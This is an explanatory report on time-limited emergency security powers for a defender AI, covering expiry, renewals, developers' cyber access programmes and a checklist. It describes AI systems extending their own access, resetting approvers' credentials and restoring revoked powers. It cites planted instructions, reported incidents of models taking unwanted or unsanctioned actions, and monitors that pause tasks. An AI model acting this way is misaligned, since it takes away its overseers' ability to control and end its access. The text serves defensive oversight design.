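A manager who fears blame for a missed attack may give too little weight to the downsides of leaving the powers in place. In this example, that keeps them in place only a day longer. Doubt that never goes away matters much more, because if p settles at 1 percent, even a manager who weighs every downside correctly will renew the powers forever.

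The company can solve this problem by reducing the loss it risks when the powers end early. If the AI can still read logs and raise an alarm, and the manager can restore its powers within five minutes, the company risks only the damage an intruder can do in that time. In the last row, that loss is $20,000, and the powers end at hour 30 even if some doubt remains. This result depends heavily on the intruder's speed. The deletions at Opexus began within six minutes, and if an intruder could cause the full $2 million loss in five, quick restoration would not help.

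Dependence on the AI could undo this benefit over time. If the AI isolates every infected machine for a year, staff may forget how to do it by hand, and the company may not replace analysts who leave. Taking the powers away would then be dangerous because nobody else could do the work. The company could test for this dependence with a drill in which people handle an incident and the AI can only advise them.

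If a company activates its AI's emergency role every week, its ordinary access rules may not fit its work, as was the case at the Norwegian hospitals. The company would do better to make the most common action, perhaps isolating a single laptop, a permanent permission that it reviews regularly. That is standing access, but the company would have chosen it openly, and it could go back to using the emergency role rarely.

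### When the defender controls identities

A defender AI with power over credentials might be able to extend its own access, a risk that most temporary administrators do not pose. The directory that holds employees' accounts often also holds the AI's role and its end time, so an emergency role that covers the whole directory might let the AI change that time. If the AI can reset the credentials of the people who approve renewals, their approval is no longer reliable evidence that a person made the decision.

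Even an AI that doesn't want to keep power might treat the loss of its own access as a fault and try to repair it, if its instructions are to keep the company's defences running. An attacker could also plant an instruction in something the AI reads, as in the CreepScope experiment.

The manager should therefore exclude the AI's own account, the approvers' accounts, the timer and the logs from the role, even in an emergency. A separate system that the AI can't administer should end the role, and should alert a person if anyone changes its end time. With these exclusions, the AI can't reset an approver's account if the intruder has taken it over, so a person has to be available to do so.

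### Why the powers might end on time

An AI can be easier to cut off than an engineer, who may remember a password or have sessions open on several servers. The company can send all the AI's orders through one gateway, a program that checks the time and the AI's permissions before passing on each order. If the emergency role expires at 08:00, the gateway refuses any later order that needs it. To rely on this, the company has to confirm that it hasn't left any other credentials within the AI's reach.

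Removing an AI's powers is also less awkward than removing a colleague's, because nobody has to tell her that she no longer needs access or risk implying that they don't trust her. Staff who rely on the AI may still object, particularly if they would have to do its work at night. So this advantage is greatest in a company whose staff have stayed in practice at doing that work themselves.

Checks for leftover powers can run daily or more often, and they will need to, because an AI may use many more grants than people do. Suppose it receives a separate short grant for each task and uses 2,000 a day. If 99.5 percent end properly, as in the earlier example, 10 a day do not. By Little's law, an average of about 450 leftover grants would be open at any time with quarterly checks (10 × 45 days), and 5 with daily checks (10 × 0.5 days). If staff take two days to close each grant after a daily check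 finds it, the average rises to 25 (10 × 2.5 days).

With the same reliability, the company in the earlier example averaged only 0.05 leftover rights open at a time with daily checks, because it issued 20 grants a day. To return to that average with 2,000 grants a day, it would have to check about every 14 minutes and close any leftovers immediately. Software can work that fast, but a team that investigates each leftover by hand can't.

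The averages also don't show how many grants a single failure leaves open. A forgetful manager usually leaves a few accounts open, but a fault in the expiry software could leave open all 2,000 of a day's grants. The check should therefore run on a different system from the one that ends the grants, so that a single fault is less likely to stop both.

### Which audit findings apply to an AI

The audits of people's access help predict what could go wrong with an AI's access, but not how often it would.

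| Finding | Does it apply to a defender AI? |
|---|---|
| At USCIS, FEMA and ICE, 33 to 84 percent of leavers' accounts missed the auditors' deadline | The percentages don't. They depend largely on how managers reported departures, and an AI has no last day at work. |
| 279 users had lost access to the IRS network but not to a sensitive system | Yes. An AI can also hold separate permissions on several systems. |
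| ICE closed accounts after 45 days without use | The method doesn't work for an AI that runs every day. The company needs the date on which it last used each permission. |
| 64 percent of working credentials leaked in 2022 still worked in January 2026 | Yes, if the AI uses the same kinds of key and token and the owner fears that replacing them will break something. |
| Hospital staff used emergency overrides for routine work | Probably. People still decide when to activate the AI's emergency role. |
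| Opexus missed one account during a dismissal call, and its owner deleted databases | The motive of a dismissed employee doesn't apply, but the speed of the damage does. |

Many of the delays in those audits happened because nobody noticed that access should have ended. A timer solves that problem, but it doesn't prevent repeated renewals, remove copies of a permission on other systems or invalidate passwords the holder has learned. Those are the failures to look for with a defender AI.

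### Terms of the developers' access programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic already loosen their models' safeguards for some defenders. Their programmes show which ways of ending access the two developers have built, but they don't test a six-hour emergency grant, because they serve people and organisations whose security work continues all year.

OpenAI describes two levels of its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak. With Daybreak Blue, some models refuse defensive work less often. Daybreak Red adds models that specialise in security and permits authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. The lowest covers work such as analysing malware and responding to incidents, and the highest covers testing systems such as power grids.

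| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End date or renewal date for an approval | None stated | None stated |
| After approval | Looser safeguards stay off until someone enables them | Off on most products, but on automatically for individual and Team plans |
| Automatic loss of access | An individual's account no longer meets the security rules | An organisation exceeds its tier's limit on users |
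| Loss of access by decision | OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion | Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies |

OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, a Malay-language application page with contract terms in English, gives OpenAI the right to end access. It also requires customers to report any material change to the information in their application. OpenAI could then learn that a security team has changed its work, but only if the customer remembers to report it.

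Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email of 2 September that its recipient published, limits the looser safeguards to one organisation and to the uses in that organisation's application. Anthropic reserves the right to revoke them, but the email doesn't give an end date.

Some credentials in these programmes do expire. Until 15 December 2026, Anthropic's lowest tier permits API keys, which programs use to reach a model, only if they last no more than seven days. After that date it permits no API keys at all. But an organisation's approval doesn't end when its key expires, so an approved organisation could obtain a new key each week.

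OpenAI came closest to time-based expiry when it gave individual members until 1 October 2026 to protect their accounts with a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that members who missed the deadline would return to the standard level of model access. OpenAI adds that these members don't regain access automatically when they correct their settings. They have to verify their identity again, and OpenAI reviews the new application. This is a useful model for emergency powers because restoring access requires a new decision. However, the deadline tested account security, so a member with the right key could keep access long after the need for it had ended.

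OpenAI has also scheduled one specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for removal from its API on 1 February 2027. It tells customers to move to the most capable cyber model available to them, so their wider access may continue or increase with the replacement.

Anthropic has also carried access forward. *Project Glasswing* describes early access to Claude Mythos Preview for its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic called this a "gated research preview" and gave no end date. According to another version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), existing members kept their access under their old terms and moved to the new tiers without reapplying, and Glasswing members moved to the highest tier. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it intended to give similar capabilities to many more organisations, and OpenAI has also said it will keep expanding its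 programme.

Neither developer presented the access as an emergency measure, so none of this breaks a promise. But it does suggest that when a grant has no end date and its holders find it useful, the next version starts from the access they already have. A company that upgrades its defender AI should therefore make a new decision about the emergency role instead of copying the old settings.

### Looser safeguards for one request at a time

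The most useful control for a six-hour grant is the setting that turns on looser safeguards. For some earlier models, a program that left out this setting got the highest level available to it. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI applies standard safeguards unless the program requests a different level. If the program stops requesting looser safeguards, they end without anyone having to remove them.

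A program that includes the setting in every request would have the looser safeguards permanently, as if its grant renewed automatically. In the scenario, the company could have its gateway add the setting only between 02:00 and 08:00, so the AI would not control the setting.

The company should also switch off the underlying permission and allow time for the change to take effect. OpenAI says that changes to an API project can take about 15 minutes and changes to a workspace about 10. It also warns that some existing organisation-wide access may continue during a migration to the new controls. In *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI tells customers to treat a new setup as not ready while the removal of an old one is pending. A company could apply the same sensible rule to emergencies and refuse a new grant, except in a serious attack, until it has confirmed that the last one ended.

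### Withdrawal after an incident

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model that can work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI paused access that year because the model, during limited internal use, took unwanted actions that the company's earlier tests had not predicted.

OpenAI then built new tests from these incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. To check the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a few of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. When it published its account several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of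 the safeguards.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that a developer can withdraw an AI's access and make its return depend on a test, but weaker evidence about defender AIs at other companies. OpenAI controlled the model, the systems it ran on and the decision to stop, and it assessed the results itself. It also had a clear reason to act, whereas expiry doesn't depend on anyone noticing an incident. The real test of an emergency grant is whether it ends at 08:00 as scheduled after a night in which the AI did everything right. OpenAI's account doesn't describe a case like that.

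When the monitor pauses a task, the user can review what happened and let the work continue if it was a false alarm. A user who urgently needs the result may be too quick to decide that the alarm was false. In an emergency grant, someone outside the response team should make that decision whenever there is time.

Ending a grant on time doesn't prevent harm while the grant is active. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that AI agents in one of its own security tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Some of the agents had their misuse safeguards switched off. The emergency role therefore needs to limit what the AI can do, as well as how long it has access. For example, the manager might let the AI isolate up to 50 machines and require a person's approval to isolate more.

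### A checklist for the grant

Whoever issues the grant should be able to answer these questions before activating it. If nobody can say what will end the powers or what their total limit is, it is safer to treat the powers as standing access and decide whether the AI should have them on that basis.

| Question | A good answer for the six-hour grant | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as the end of the incident? | A test written in advance, such as 12 hours with no sign of the intruder | "When the attack is over" |
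| Who holds the timer? | A system that the AI can't administer | The AI can edit the directory entry that contains its end time |
| Who can renew? | The on-call manager once, then someone outside the response team | Software renews the grant, or the same manager always does |
| What is the total cap? | 30 hours for the incident, including every renewal | A new ticket restarts the count |
| What does the company refuse at expiry? | New isolations and resets, including orders still in a queue | It refuses new logins but leaves open sessions and queued orders alone |
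| What can the AI still do? | Read logs, raise alerts and ask for its powers back | Its ordinary monitoring stops too, so staff are afraid to let the grant end |
| Who takes over unfinished work? | Named staff who can reconnect machines and help employees sign in | Only the AI can undo what it did |
| Who verifies the ending? | Someone who neither approved the grant nor worked on the incident | The closed ticket is the only proof |

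The verifier can use the same before-and-after checks as for an engineer's grant, starting from a record made before 02:00.

A company can rehearse this when no real attack is under way. It activates the AI's role for an hour on a few test machines, lets it expire in the middle of a simulated attack, and times how long staff need to take over and how long the manager needs to restore the powers. If restoration takes an hour instead of five minutes, the manager will have a good reason to keep renewing the role during a real attack, so the company should fix that delay first.
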